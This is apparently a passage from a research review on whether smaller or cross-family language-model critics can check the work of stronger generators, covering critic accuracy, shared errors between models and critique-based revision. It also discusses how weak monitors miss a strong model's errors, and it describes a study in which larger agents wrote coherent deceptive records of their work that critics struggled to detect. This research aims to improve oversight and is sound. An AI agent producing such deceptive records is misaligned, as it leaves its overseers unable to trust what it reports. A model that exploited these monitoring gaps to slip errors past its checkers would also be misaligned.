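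Zhou and colleagues found a similar pattern when GPT-4o checked answers to 181 fairly easy maths problems. Checking improved accuracy most for weak to medium generators. It cut Gemma2-27B's lead in accuracy over Gemma2-9B from 10.3 points to 2.5. The small model Qwen3-4B was right 93.8% of the time alone and 95.4% after GPT-4o filtered its answers, about the same as GPT-4o's own 95.2%. GPT-4o also wrote less than half as much text when checking an answer as when solving the problem. In all of these cases, the critic was more capable than the generators it checked.

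### When a better solver is a better critic

Zhou and colleagues found that models that solved more problems were also more accurate critics, on average over all problems. They scored critics by balanced accuracy, the average of the acceptance and detection rates, on which guessing scores 50%. When they separated the problems by difficulty, the relationship between solving and critiquing took three forms.

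On medium-difficulty problems, which the 15 models solved 40–50% of the time on average, critics improved steadily with their own problem-solving ability (correlation above 0.9).

On hard problems, models that were better at solving the problems were only slightly better critics. In one group of hard maths problems, Qwen3-32B solved about 60% and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, yet both had a balanced accuracy of around 70% as critics. In the other two subject areas, better solvers were no better as critics. The researchers' explanation is that even the best of these models could not solve such problems reliably enough to check them. If so, a critic that solved nearly all of them might do much better, but the study included no such model.

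On easy problems, critics got steadily better at checking as the share of problems they could solve themselves rose to about 90%. Above that, small gains in solving went with large gains in checking. On the easiest maths problems, solving ability was no longer a useful guide to checking ability. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved almost everything, but their balanced accuracy differed by about 10 points. Zhou and colleagues suggest that such critics differ in whether they notice subtle mistakes, as in the primes example.

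"Hard" and "easy" are relative to the 15 models in the grid, so a problem that was hard for them may be easy for a 2026 model. But the most capable models will always have some problems they can barely solve, and the results for hard problems are the best guide to how a weaker critic would perform on those.

Critics struggle with hard problems partly because they often solve the problem themselves and compare the results, which fails when their own solution is wrong. In one example, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball into Bob's bag, and Bob then moves a random ball from his bag into hers. The task is to find the probability that the two bags end up with the same contents. After Alice's move, Bob has six balls, two of which share a colour. The bags will match only if he picks one of those two, so the probability is 2/6, or 1/3. Qwen2.5-3B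 got this right, but GPT-4o, acting as the critic, calculated 1/5 and rejected the answer.

GPT-4.1-mini checked GPT-4o's critiques for such mistakes. On hard problems, it found them in 39.1% of the critiques that wrongly rejected a correct answer. This explains why acceptance rates drop as problems get harder.

A critic that compares answers with its own can even score below 50% balanced accuracy, the level of guessing. Suppose a question has three options and the critic always picks a wrong one. It then rejects every correct answer. If the wrong answers are evenly split between the two wrong options, it also accepts half of them, so its balanced accuracy is only 25%. With ten options, fewer wrong answers would match the critic's by chance, and its balanced accuracy would be about 44%. Zhou and colleagues found critics scoring below 50% on hard reasoning problems, some of which have three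 options, but not on the ten-option knowledge questions.

Faulty solutions don't explain the very low detection rates for strong generators as easily. A critic that solved every problem independently would reject any answer that differed from its own, including most wrong ones. To accept 83% of Qwen3-32B's wrong answers, Qwen2.5-72B must often have made the same mistake or followed the generator's reasoning instead of its own. Detection still fell when the prompt made the critic solve the problem first, so telling a critic to work independently is not enough to prevent the decline.

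### Why GPT-4o and a 7B critic end up level

Zhou and colleagues compared a small critic, Qwen2.5-7B, with GPT-4o on the work of weak, medium and strong generators. The small critic sometimes helped almost as much as GPT-4o. GPT-4o's advantage shrank as the generators got stronger, and it was also smaller on the easiest and hardest problems.

On easy problems, both critics, GPT-4o and the 7B model, recognise correct answers, and there are few errors to remove. On the hardest problems, GPT-4o's extra ability makes little difference to its verdicts. When the generator is strong, both critics miss most of the errors that a better critic would need to catch to outperform a weaker one. For the strongest generator on the language-reasoning problems, both critics caught less than 50% of the errors, and the 7B model caught more than GPT-4o. GPT-4o still had slightly higher balanced accuracy because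 it accepted more correct answers.

The gap would narrow somewhat anyway, since verifier gains shrink when a generator makes few errors. The researchers therefore grouped problems by how often each generator solved them, so they could compare generators at similar accuracy, and the gap still narrowed.

Verifier gains were small wherever the 7B critic and GPT-4o performed similarly, peaking at about 10 points for strong generators. In these cases, a developer could reasonably switch to the 7B critic to save money, since GPT-4o would add little. But their similar performance isn't evidence that a 7B model can supervise a strong generator, because GPT-4o couldn't supervise one well either.

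### Checking proofs by frontier models

All the generators in Zhou's grid are now well behind the best models. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested critics on proofs by three of the leading models of 2025: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. The problems came from recent competitions such as the International Mathematical Olympiad. Human experts spent more than 500 hours in total marking the 1,860 steps in 200 proofs, so the labels don't depend on whether the final answer matches an answer key.

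When the three models judged each other's proofs and their own, all of them caught errors most easily in those by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest prover. This agrees with the larger grid. But Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors were the hardest to catch, even though GPT-5 produced more proofs that were fully correct, so the difficulty of catching errors doesn't follow the prover's strength exactly. Pandit and colleagues didn't match the models' errors by problem. They also counted every step that relied on an earlier mistake as wrong, which may have made a model with long chains of bad steps look easier to check.

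The study also compared 29 critics. From the best critic to the worst, detection rates fell towards zero and acceptance rates rose towards 100%, so the weakest critics approved almost every step. The ranking roughly followed the models' ability to solve hard maths problems, but not always their size. On whole proofs, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b both had a balanced accuracy of 83.9%, while Llama-3.3-70B scored only 57.0%. GPT-5 led with 89.7%, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 78.2%.

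The small model had more difficulty finding where a proof went wrong. When asked for the first mistaken step, gpt-oss-20b scored 46.1%, against 64.0% for gpt-oss-120b. When the researchers asked it to judge every step and took the first one it rejected as its answer, its score rose to 66.4%, close to the larger model's 69.7%. Much of its weakness therefore came from how they had asked the question.

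Pandit and colleagues suggest that critics may not need to be as powerful as frontier generators, because when each model checked its own proofs, it usually judged a larger share of steps correctly than it had written correctly. This result offers limited support, since a model that approved all its own steps would score exactly as well at checking as at writing. The comparison also doesn't test whether a weaker model can check a stronger one.

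*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi et al., 2026) compared GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with four open models of 20 billion to 122 billion parameters. The critics judged model-written proofs of olympiad-level problems that experts had already graded. Balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, a fairly small gap given the likely difference in size. Almost all of the gap came from missed errors. On average, the smaller critics accepted 13.3 percentage points more of the flawed proofs than the frontier models did, but the two groups' rates of rejecting correct proofs differed by only 1.1 points.

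Naik and colleagues read some of the critiques in which a critic had approved a flawed proof and found two common patterns. In one, the critic repeated the flawed argument and declared it valid, much as Qwen2.5-72B did with GPT-4o's answer about the primes. In the other, the critic filled a gap in the proof with its own argument and credited the generator with it. Knowing more mathematics may make the second mistake easier to make, because a critic can fill a gap without noticing only if it knows enough to fill it.

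With a strict prompt that asked for a step-by-step check, most models accepted almost no flawed proofs, but they also rejected many correct ones. GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy fell by 27.3 points. A high detection rate can therefore reflect a critic's strictness more than its ability to tell correct proofs from flawed ones.

### Code that passes its tests

*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, November 2026) found a similarly small gap between cheap and expensive critics of code. Three Claude models reviewed 90 patches (proposed changes to a program) that AI agents had written to fix reported problems in Django, a widely used web framework. The critics could read the whole code base and run their own tests. All 90 patches had passed a benchmark's original tests, but stricter tests, followed by a manual check of the labels, showed that 55 were wrong.

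Among the three critics, the effort setting, which controls how much work a model does before answering, mattered more than the choice of model. At high effort, Opus 5.5 rejected 55% of the wrong patches, Sonnet 5.5 rejected 51% and Haiku 5.5, the cheapest, rejected 49%. At low effort, the figures were 33%, 35% and 22%. Over all 810 reviews, the critics rejected 41% of the wrong patches and 9% of the correct ones.

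The study didn't compare weak and strong generators. But all the wrong patches had already passed one set of tests, which filtered out the more obvious errors, so the remaining errors probably resemble those of a strong generator. The labels are a serious weakness because, for 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the original problem report may not require the behaviour that the stricter tests check. Some of the "missed errors" may therefore have been reasonable approvals.

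### Critics that reject too much

Some critics lean towards rejection. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) gave models proofs in a lightly formal style, some with a planted error. Every model's more common mistake was rejecting a correct proof. DeepSeek-V3 rejected all 247 correct proofs for nonexistent errors. The models also varied widely in how many planted errors they missed, with DeepSeek-Reasoner missing 28 of 53 and Gemini 3.1 missing none.

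*VerifierBench* (2026) found the same bias toward rejection in programs that 19 models wrote to check other agents' work. The programs were better at rejecting bad work than at accepting good work, often because they imposed requirements that weren't in the task, and some programs rejected everything.

These tests differ from Zhou's grid in where the errors came from or in what the critic had to produce. Planted errors are easier to find, perhaps because they interrupt an argument that was sound before someone changed it, while a generator's own error tends to shape the steps that follow. But planted errors are not always easy to find. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 20 models graded olympiad solutions with carefully planted flaws, and none agreed with the experts' grades as closely as two experts agreed with each other.

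### Size grids from 2026

As of December 2026, no published study seems to have repeated Zhou's design with 2026 frontier models as both critics and generators. The proof and code studies use newer models but mainly vary the critic.

In a smaller grid, *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested six models as both generators and critics on questions about medical images. After adjusting for how lenient each critic was and how hard each generator's errors were to spot, it found that models were still more likely to accept a wrong answer if they had written it themselves. Detection rates on a grid's diagonal, where each model checks its own answers, may therefore be lower than the generator's strength alone would produce.

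*FormalJudge* (2026) used four sizes of Qwen2.5, from 7B to 72B, as both critics and agents (models that carry out a task over many steps). Each critic had to tell deceptive records of an agent's work from honest ones, with 200 of each for every agent size. Critics that only read the records struggled when larger agents had invented a coherent story, and writing out their reasoning first didn't reliably help.

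The alternative was to have the critic only extract individual facts from the record, and a logic program worked out whether those facts met the task's requirements. This method stayed above 90% accuracy for every size of agent, and a 7B critic using it did far better on the 72B agent's records than the best critic without it. It works only if someone can state the requirements as logical rules, which is possible for many agent tasks but much harder for an olympiad proof.

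## Does a critic from a different model family catch more?

A critic that makes the same mistake as the generator will accept the wrong answer, however large the critic is. Models in one family share much of their training, so they may share mistakes. If they do, a small critic from another family might catch errors that a larger critic from the generator's own family misses. Lu and colleagues came close to testing this idea when they compared critics on their own answers, answers from other models in the same family, and answers from other families.

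### Checking relatives and outsiders

The abstract of their paper gives a total of 37 models, with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, but the main results on critics come from 21 post-trained models in four families: Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1. (Post-training is the later stage of training that teaches a model to follow instructions or reason at length. A base model has learned to predict text but has not had post-training.) The description of the experiment covers these 21 models and another 12. The remaining four are base Llama models, which appear in the paper's full list.

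Lu and colleagues compared generator-critic pairs by verifier gain, the rise in accuracy from keeping only the answers the critic accepts. To test whether this measure predicts real improvements, they took the three smallest models from each family and ran all 144 pairings. The generator kept answering a problem until the critic accepted an answer or ten attempts had failed, in which case the last attempt counted. Pairs with a higher verifier gain did improve more, and the correlation was stronger with ten attempts than with three. This makes sense because the measure assumes unlimited attempts. If a critic accepts one answer in five, it rejects all of the first three 51% of the time, but all of the first ten only 11% of the time.

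Gains were smallest when models checked their own answers, slightly larger when they checked answers from their own family, and largest when they checked answers from other families. The pattern was clearest for Qwen3 and DeepSeek. One explanation the researchers offer is that these models already check their work while solving a problem. Phrases such as "wait" and "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those by Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. If so, a second check by the same model would find few remaining errors.

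The other explanation is that critics are more likely to accept reasoning that resembles their own. The researchers measured how similar two models' solutions were by converting each solution into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Critics accepted more wrong answers from generators whose solutions resembled theirs. Across families, verifier gain also fell as similarity rose.

Part of the cross-family advantage may have a simpler explanation. Qwen3 and DeepSeek models were particularly good solvers, so generators from those families were strong, while the other families included many weaker generators, whose answers are easier to improve by checking. The averages don't adjust for this difference. The results on similarity have the same problem, because two accurate models will often write similar correct solutions, which leaves little for a critic to improve.

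The study's family labels are also imprecise. Its DeepSeek models are Qwen models that DeepSeek trained further on the output of its larger R1 model, so some "cross-family" pairs have a common ancestor.

### Why a larger relative can accept more errors

Larger critics were more accurate overall and rejected fewer correct answers. But they often also accepted more wrong answers, for example when DeepSeek models judged other DeepSeek models. This is surprising because the within-family averages exclude each model's own answers, so the largest DeepSeek critic judged only smaller models, whose errors should have been easier to catch.

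Critics that were better at solving problems accepted more wrong answers from their own family but slightly fewer from other families. So even if larger critics approve more answers of every kind, that can't fully explain the results. Post-training had a similar effect on the Qwen models, making them accept more of their own wrong answers but increasing their verifier gains on other families' work. *Verification Mirage*, the medical-image study, found the same bias towards a model's own errors in all six of its critics.

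Lu and colleagues don't report separate results for critics smaller than their generators, but the within-family average for each family's smallest model covers only larger generators. These smallest critics tended to be the least accurate in their family. They rejected more correct answers than the family's larger critics did but didn't consistently accept more wrong ones, so false alarms were a large part of their weakness.

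The averages for cross-family checking combine generators of every size. The critic had fewer parameters than the generator in 64 of the 144 resampling pairs, but the published charts don't show those pairs separately. The study therefore can't settle whether a small critic from a different family works better than a large one from the generator's own family.

### Measuring shared mistakes

To compare two models' mistakes fairly, a measure has to allow for their accuracy, since two accurate models will agree on most questions even if their mistakes are unrelated. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, introduced one for multiple-choice questions:

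similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two models would agree, given their accuracies, if their mistakes were independent and spread evenly over the wrong options. A score of 0 means the models agree no more often than this, and a score of 1 means they always agree. The full version of the score uses the probability each model gives to every option, rather than just the option it chooses.

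Suppose two models each answer 80 out of 100 four-option questions correctly. Both are right on 70 questions, each is right on 10 that the other gets wrong, and both are wrong on the last 10. Chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + (0.2 × 0.2) ÷ 3, or about 65%. If the models choose the same wrong option on all of the last 10 questions, they agree on 80 questions and their similarity is 0.42. If they choose different wrong options on all 10, they agree on 70 questions and their similarity is 0.13.

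Goel and colleagues had nine models judge free-text answers by 39 models, without an answer key. All nine judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers adjusted for the answering models' accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, to be correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% on the multiple-choice version of the test and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51%.

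Judges may score similar models higher because they make the same mistakes, rather than out of favouritism. If a judge compares answers with its own solution, as critics in Zhou's grid often did, a shared mistake looks like a correct answer. The effect was stronger for small judges, which would fit this explanation because more of their own answers are wrong. After the adjustment for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and score was 0.60–0.65 for the five judges with fewer than 30 billion parameters, and 0.35–0.45 for the four larger ones. Choosing a critic that is unlike the generator therefore helps more when the critic is small.

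The same paper has some evidence that small models contain knowledge that larger ones lack. The researchers fine-tuned models of 1–3 billion parameters on a task and used their answers to train models of 7–9 billion. The larger models improved more on tasks where their mistakes had differed more from those of the small models. But after fine-tuning, the small models were on average 4.1 points more accurate than the larger models had been before this training.

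### A small outsider or a large relative?

Different mistakes help only if the critic doesn't also make many more of them. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a formula that separates the two effects. If two models accept shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of a set of false claims, and their errors have a correlation of *ρ*, the share that both accept is:

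shared errors = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from correlated errors. The table applies the formula to a generator that accepts 20% of false claims. It uses average correlations from the study and invented error rates.

| Critic | False claims the critic accepts | Correlation with generator's errors | False claims both accept |
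|---|---|---|---|
| Large relative | 20% | 0.36 | 9.8% |
| Equally accurate outsider | 20% | 0.26 | 8.2% |
| Less accurate outsider | 30% | 0.26 | 10.8% |

A critic from a different family does better than one from the same family only if it accepts fewer than about 26% of false claims. A small critic could easily exceed that. The calculation also leaves out how often the critic rejects true claims, which small critics were especially prone to do in the Lu experiment.

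Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters. They read the models' judgements with probes, which are simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activity. With one kind of probe, the two models in a pair both accepted 8.9% of false claims when they came from different families, compared with 9.8% when they came from the same family. With another kind, pairs from different families did slightly worse, at 8.9% against 8.4%. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the choice of models mattered far more than whether they came from the same family.

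In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) had models review 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6, including code and tutorials, with five planted errors in each. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a lightweight model from another developer, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work in a new session. GPT-5.4, a much stronger model from a third developer, wasn't significantly better than Claude either, but it found some different errors. Of the errors that GPT-5.4 or Claude found, only 41% were found by both.

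This is the most direct evidence against relying on a small reviewer from another model family, but it is limited. The errors were planted, not the generator's own, so Claude was less likely to share them, and the test may understate what an outside reviewer adds. Song also didn't separate the effect of a different developer from the effect of the reviewer's ability.

### Do strong models make the same mistakes?

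A critic from a different model family would have less of an advantage if all strong models came to make the same mistakes. Goel and colleagues found signs of this among 130 open models. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each one with models from other developers in the same group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even after the adjustment for chance. The trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions, and question difficulty explained little of it.

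Most of the 2026 evidence also suggests convergence between model families. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked models which of two responses was better. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose the response labelled as better 91–93% of the time on one benchmark, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, compared with 0.20 for five small open models. Among the leading models, errors were correlated about as strongly between models from different companies (0.42) as between three Gemini models (0.40).

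Wrong labels in the benchmark could explain much of this. Suppose 4% of the labels are wrong and each judge independently errs on 4% of questions. Judges that answer the mislabelled questions correctly will all be marked wrong, which alone would produce a correlation of about 0.46. Hossain and colleagues tested the effect of wrong labels on their small judges and found little change, but those judges made so many real errors that a few wrong labels would hardly matter.

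Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that among 15 models current in mid-2026, family made little difference to how correlated the models' errors were. The correlation was 0.53 within families and 0.46 across them on a mix of standard benchmarks, and 0.40 and 0.38 on a harder test. In a larger pool of 67 models, every model failed on the same 17 of 330 maths problems, though errors in the answer key could explain some of these failures.

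Strong models don't always make the same errors. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), Claude and Gemini were the two best models on a set of 62 tasks, and their errors were almost uncorrelated (0.12). A group of weaker models had an average correlation of 0.90. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) also found shared errors among small models. On rough numerical estimates, the errors of different small models had a correlation of 0.59, with no clear difference between models from the same family and models from different families.

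The 2026 work provides moderate evidence that leading models share many mistakes, and stronger evidence that models from different developers don't necessarily make different mistakes. This weakens the case for using one leading model to check another, but it matters less for a small critic, whose errors may differ from a leading model's regardless of family. In the study of paired responses, the errors of leading and small models had a correlation of only 0.07.

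That low correlation doesn't make the small models good critics, because a judge that chose at random would have a correlation of zero with any other judge. The small models in that comparison chose the better response only 66% of the time, so many of their disagreements with a leading model would have been false alarms.

Developers can compare models' responses instead of relying on family names. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) measured how well a compression program could shrink two models' responses together, which shows how many patterns of wording and structure they share. Among 38 models, pairs with fewer shared patterns gave the same wrong answers less often on all ten benchmarks, though the relationship was modest. Differences in the meaning of the responses didn't help predict shared errors once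 the researchers accounted for these patterns.

### Surprise as a sign of error

A critic may also respond differently to a wrong answer even when it can't identify it as wrong. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) measured how unlikely one model's answer was according to another model's probabilities. The critic processes the question and answer without writing anything, and the researchers record the probability it gives to each token (a word or part of a word) in the answer. They combine these probabilities into a score called perplexity, which is 2 if the critic gives every token a probability of one in two, and 100 if it gives every token a probability of one in 100.

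For example, Llama-3-8B answered that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942. The correct year is 1941, and Qwen2.5-7B assigned a low probability to Llama's answer, which signalled the error.

The researchers measured how often a wrong answer had a higher perplexity than a correct one, so guessing would score 0.5. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the average was 0.73, compared with 0.59 for a signal based on the generator's own uncertainty. Asking the critic directly whether the answer was correct was barely better than guessing. As with the summaries in the Saunders experiment, models had useful information that they didn't state.

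Some of the best results came from models of similar size but different families. Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.90 when it checked OLMo-7B, but 0.84 when it checked Qwen2.5-0.5B, a smaller model from its own family. Gorbett and Jana conclude that on this kind of task, a critic that differs from the generator doesn't also need to be much stronger.

However, they never tested a critic that was less accurate than its generator, and the signal was poor when the two were almost equal. In five pairs across the benchmarks, the two models' accuracies were within about three percentage points of each other, and these pairs scored between 0.42 and 0.62. The lowest score came from Qwen2.5-7B checking Mistral-7B on trivia questions. The researchers attribute it to similar gaps in the two models' knowledge, which made the wrong answers unsurprising to the critic. A weaker critic would probably have more of these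 gaps.

Perplexity was also a poor guide to errors in maths. On the GSM8K school problems it scored only 0.62 on average, though most critics were much better at maths than the generators. When the critic solved each problem itself and compared the final answers, the average rose to 0.90, but this requires a critic that can usually solve the problem.

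## Can a smaller critic's comments improve a larger model's answer?

Verdicts and scores can only sort a generator's answers, but a written critique can also help a reviser, often the generator itself, improve them. Writing critiques suits a small critic better than giving verdicts, because the reviser can do the hardest part of the work.

### What the critic can leave to the reviser

Yang, Harris and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Capacity Allocation in Self-Refinement Pipelines*, gave their models a worked example of critiquing and revising a plan. A visitor to San Francisco starts at 9 a.m. and wants to meet four people in four districts. In the first plan, the visitor meets James in the morning, waits until 7:30 p.m. for Kevin, and leaves Emily and Joseph until after 8 p.m. The critique is that Emily is free only until 3:30 p.m. and Joseph only until 3 p.m. In the revised plan, the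 visitor meets James, Joseph and Emily by 1 p.m. and Kevin in the evening.

To write this critique, the critic only has to compare two meeting times with a list of when people are free, but the reviser has to find an order for the meetings that works for all four people and allows for travel.

A critique can also be much vaguer and still help. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), Jin, Li and colleagues argue that a weak critic only needs to point the reviser in a direction that isn't misleading, for example by suggesting that a condition is missing. It doesn't need to solve the problem or find every error.

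*Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (Wu and Raghunathan, 2026) includes an example in which a sequence begins with the numbers 1 to 2020, and every later term is the average of the 2020 terms before it. The task is to find the limit, rounded down. The generator took the average of the first 2020 terms and answered 1010. The critique included the fact that repeated averaging leads to a different limit, but not the value of that limit. A capable reviser could then work out that later starting terms enter more averages, so term *i* gets weight *i* and the limit is (1² + 2² + … + 2020²) ÷ (1 + 2 + … + 2020) = 1347.

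Bad advice has a cost, because a reviser can also spoil a correct answer. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, track both effects. If *p* is the generator's accuracy, *f* is the share of wrong answers that revision fixes and *b* is the share of right answers that it breaks, then:

change in accuracy = (1 − *p*)*f* − *pb*

Suppose revision fixes 30% of wrong answers and breaks 5% of right ones. A generator that is right half the time gains 12.5 percentage points in accuracy, but one that is right 90% of the time loses 1.5 points, because it has few wrong answers to fix and many right ones to break. Revision would help the second generator only if it fixed wrong answers at more than nine times the rate at which it broke right ones.

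### Changing one model's size at a time

Yang and colleagues tested how much the size of each model matters. In their main experiment, they used Qwen3-32B for two of the three models and varied the third from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters. The experiment covered five tasks: planning meetings, summarising news articles, solving logic puzzles, speeding up computer programs and writing a missing sentence in a story.

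The table shows the gap between the best and worst scores when only one model's size changed. The last column gives two figures for the gain from a 0.6B critic over a no-critique control, because the researchers averaged it once over generator sizes and once over reviser sizes.

| Task and score | Generator size varies | Critic size varies | Reviser size varies | Gain from a 0.6B critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
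| Meetings (% of plans that work) | 16.0 | 9.0 | 32.0 | 9.7 / 10.3 |
| News (% of key points covered) | 10.0 | 8.0 | 23.4 | 4.6 / 5.2 |
| Puzzles (% of cells correct) | 8.7 | 3.9 | 13.4 | 8.0 / 7.9 |
| Code (% of programs correct and faster) | 28.0 | 4.0 | 50.0 | 9.0 / 11.1 |
| Stories (GPT-4's rating) | 2.8 | 0.6 | 5.6 | 3.7 / 4.0 |

The critic's size mattered least in every task, and the same was true with Google's Gemma 3 models, from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters. Yang and colleagues call performance "highly insensitive" to the critic's size. That description fits the code and story tasks better than the other three. On meeting planning, the choice of critic changed the score by 9 points, more than half as much as the choice of generator did. On news summaries, the choice of critic mattered nearly as much as the choice of generator.

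The gains in the last column are averages that include small generators and revisers, so they don't show how much a 0.6B critic helps when both other models have 32 billion parameters. They also don't show whether revising without a critique made the original answers better or worse. On the story task, adding a 0.6B critic made more difference than the choice of generator, which is surprising for such a small critic. Perhaps a reviser with no guidance tends to spoil good sentences, and having something specific to fix prevents this.

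The researchers scored samples of 50 critiques by hand to see why the critic's size mattered so little. On the logic puzzles, 64% of the 0.6B critic's comments and 70% of the 32B critic's were not misleading. When the large critic was right, the small critic usually gave sound advice too, but the small critic missed more errors.

In one case, a plan gave Ronald 60 minutes instead of the required 75 and scheduled Nancy for 10:50, though she wasn't free until 11:15. The small critic flagged only the error in Ronald's meeting. If the reviser had only made that meeting 15 minutes longer, Nancy's would have moved to 11:05, still too early. The plan would have scored zero, because partly valid plans get no credit. A small critic's incomplete advice is therefore enough only if the reviser rechecks the rest of the plan.

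Small revisers often made answers worse. With a 32B generator and a 32B critic, 12 of the 30 combinations of task and reviser size scored worse than the unrevised answers. Yang and colleagues examined 50 cases in which a 0.6B reviser had made an answer worse. In 41 of them, the reviser changed correct parts of the answer while trying to follow a critique that wasn't misleading. In the other nine, it followed bad advice that the 32B reviser ignored. The researchers chose these 50 cases because the small reviser had failed and the large one had done better, so the sample doesn't show how often a 32B reviser follows bad advice.

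### Why better critiques may not help

*Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (Kim, Khalifa and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern on 1,000 writing tasks. Replacing a small critic with a larger one raised the revised text's score by 0.02 to 0.15 points out of 10. Replacing a small reviser with a larger one, with the same critique, raised it by 0.31 to 0.56 points.

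A judge model rated the larger critics' critiques higher, but the revisers couldn't always carry them out. For one martial-arts story, an 8B critic suggested adding a rival and giving the mentor a larger role, and the 8B reviser did most of this. A 32B critic asked for coordinated changes to the symbolism, motives, climax, ending and dialogue. Its critique received a higher rating, but the reviser made only a few isolated changes. This is a reason to fit a large critic's advice to what a small reviser can do, though it may apply less when the reviser is the larger model.

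Xie and colleagues reported a less favourable result, concluding that critics weaker than their generators usually make answers worse. They paired 7B, 14B and 32B versions of Qwen2.5-Coder as generators and critics on competitive programming problems, and gave the critics the results of running the code. The 7B critic lowered the number of problems solved by the 7B and 14B generators and made no difference to the 32B generator.

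However, the published percentages suggest that each generator had solved only about ten problems before revision, so a 10% change is about one problem. The 14B critic also raised the 32B generator's score by 30%, or about three problems, which doesn't fit the general conclusion. These results are too noisy to outweigh the larger study by Yang and colleagues.

That study allowed only one round of revision and capped each output at 700 tokens, roughly 500 words. The cap left little room for the long reasoning that Qwen3 models can do, so even a mediocre critique may have helped by adding to the total reasoning. The researchers also left out plans with more than five people and puzzles with more than ten cells, because even their largest model struggled with them. A 0.6B critic might help much less on those problems.

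In the code task, the worked example for the critics includes a comment about a slow loop in the original program, even though the optimised program under review no longer contains that loop. Critics of any size that imitated the example could have repeated advice the generator had already followed.

### A second attempt or a useful critique?

Jin and colleagues tested larger models on harder questions. Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, criticised answers by Phi-4, with 14 billion, on GPQA Diamond and IFEval. GPQA Diamond is a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, and IFEval tests whether a response follows instructions that a program can check. Qwen3-1.7B criticised Qwen3-8B's answers to 60 problems from the American maths competition AIME. In both cases, the larger model then revised its answer.

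| Test | One attempt, no critique | One attempt, revised | Any of 16 correct, no critique | Any of 16 correct, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 50.5% | 52.0% | 83.8% | 90.4% |
| IFEval | 61.6% | 72.1% | 77.8% | 90.8% |
| AIME | 71.7% | 75.0% | 86.7% | 90.0% |

The gain on IFEval is large. The single-attempt gain on AIME is two problems out of 60, which is still notable because the 1.7B critic solved only 40% of these problems itself. The 16-attempt scores are of little use on GPQA, because a model guessing at random among four options would have a 99% chance of being right at least once in 16 tries. Revision could raise this score just by making the answers more varied.

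The comparison is also uneven because each revised answer requires two answers from the large model, plus a critique. When both methods used 16 answers from the large model, eight revised attempts scored 88.1% on IFEval, compared with 77.8% for 16 unrevised attempts. On AIME, the unrevised attempts scored slightly higher, at 86.7% compared with 85.0%.

The more serious problem is that Jin and colleagues didn't ask the large model to revise its answers without a critique. Their results suggest that doing so would have improved its answers on IFEval. They reran the revisions using, where possible, critiques that had led the model to replace a right answer with a wrong one. Even with these "worst" critiques, the revised answers scored higher than the unrevised ones at every number of attempts, by 6.7 points for a single attempt. Checking a response against its instructions a second time may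 explain much of this gain. The evidence isn't conclusive, because some questions had no harmful critique, so the "worst" set probably includes some ordinary ones.

On GPQA, the worst critiques lowered the score below that of unrevised answers when the model had two or more attempts. Part of that drop may come from reusing a single critique for all the attempts at a question, which probably made the attempts more alike. Answers revised with randomly chosen critiques also scored below unrevised answers when the model had two or four attempts.

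Kim and colleagues ran the missing control, on writing tasks and with a critic and reviser that both had 8 billion parameters. The unrevised texts averaged 72.33 points out of 100, and the researchers measured how much different kinds of feedback added:

| Feedback given to the reviser | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| None | 0.97 |
| The same general advice for every text | 1.01 |
| A critique of a different text | 0.55 |
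| An untrained 120B critic's critique of this text | 1.49 |
| A specially trained 8B critic's critique of this text | 2.78 |

When the model tried again without feedback, it improved about a third as much as it did with the trained critic's comments and two-thirds as much as with the 120B critic's. The rest of the trained critic's gain depended on comments specific to the text, since critiques of other texts did worse than no critique. But the small critic relied on a larger model, because a 120B model supplied the rewards in its training.

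Saunders and colleagues had already found in 2022 that this control matters. Revisions made with critiques were better than second attempts made without them only when the researchers generated several critiques and kept the most helpful one. With roughly the same computing power, generating several revisions without critiques and keeping the best one seemed to work better.

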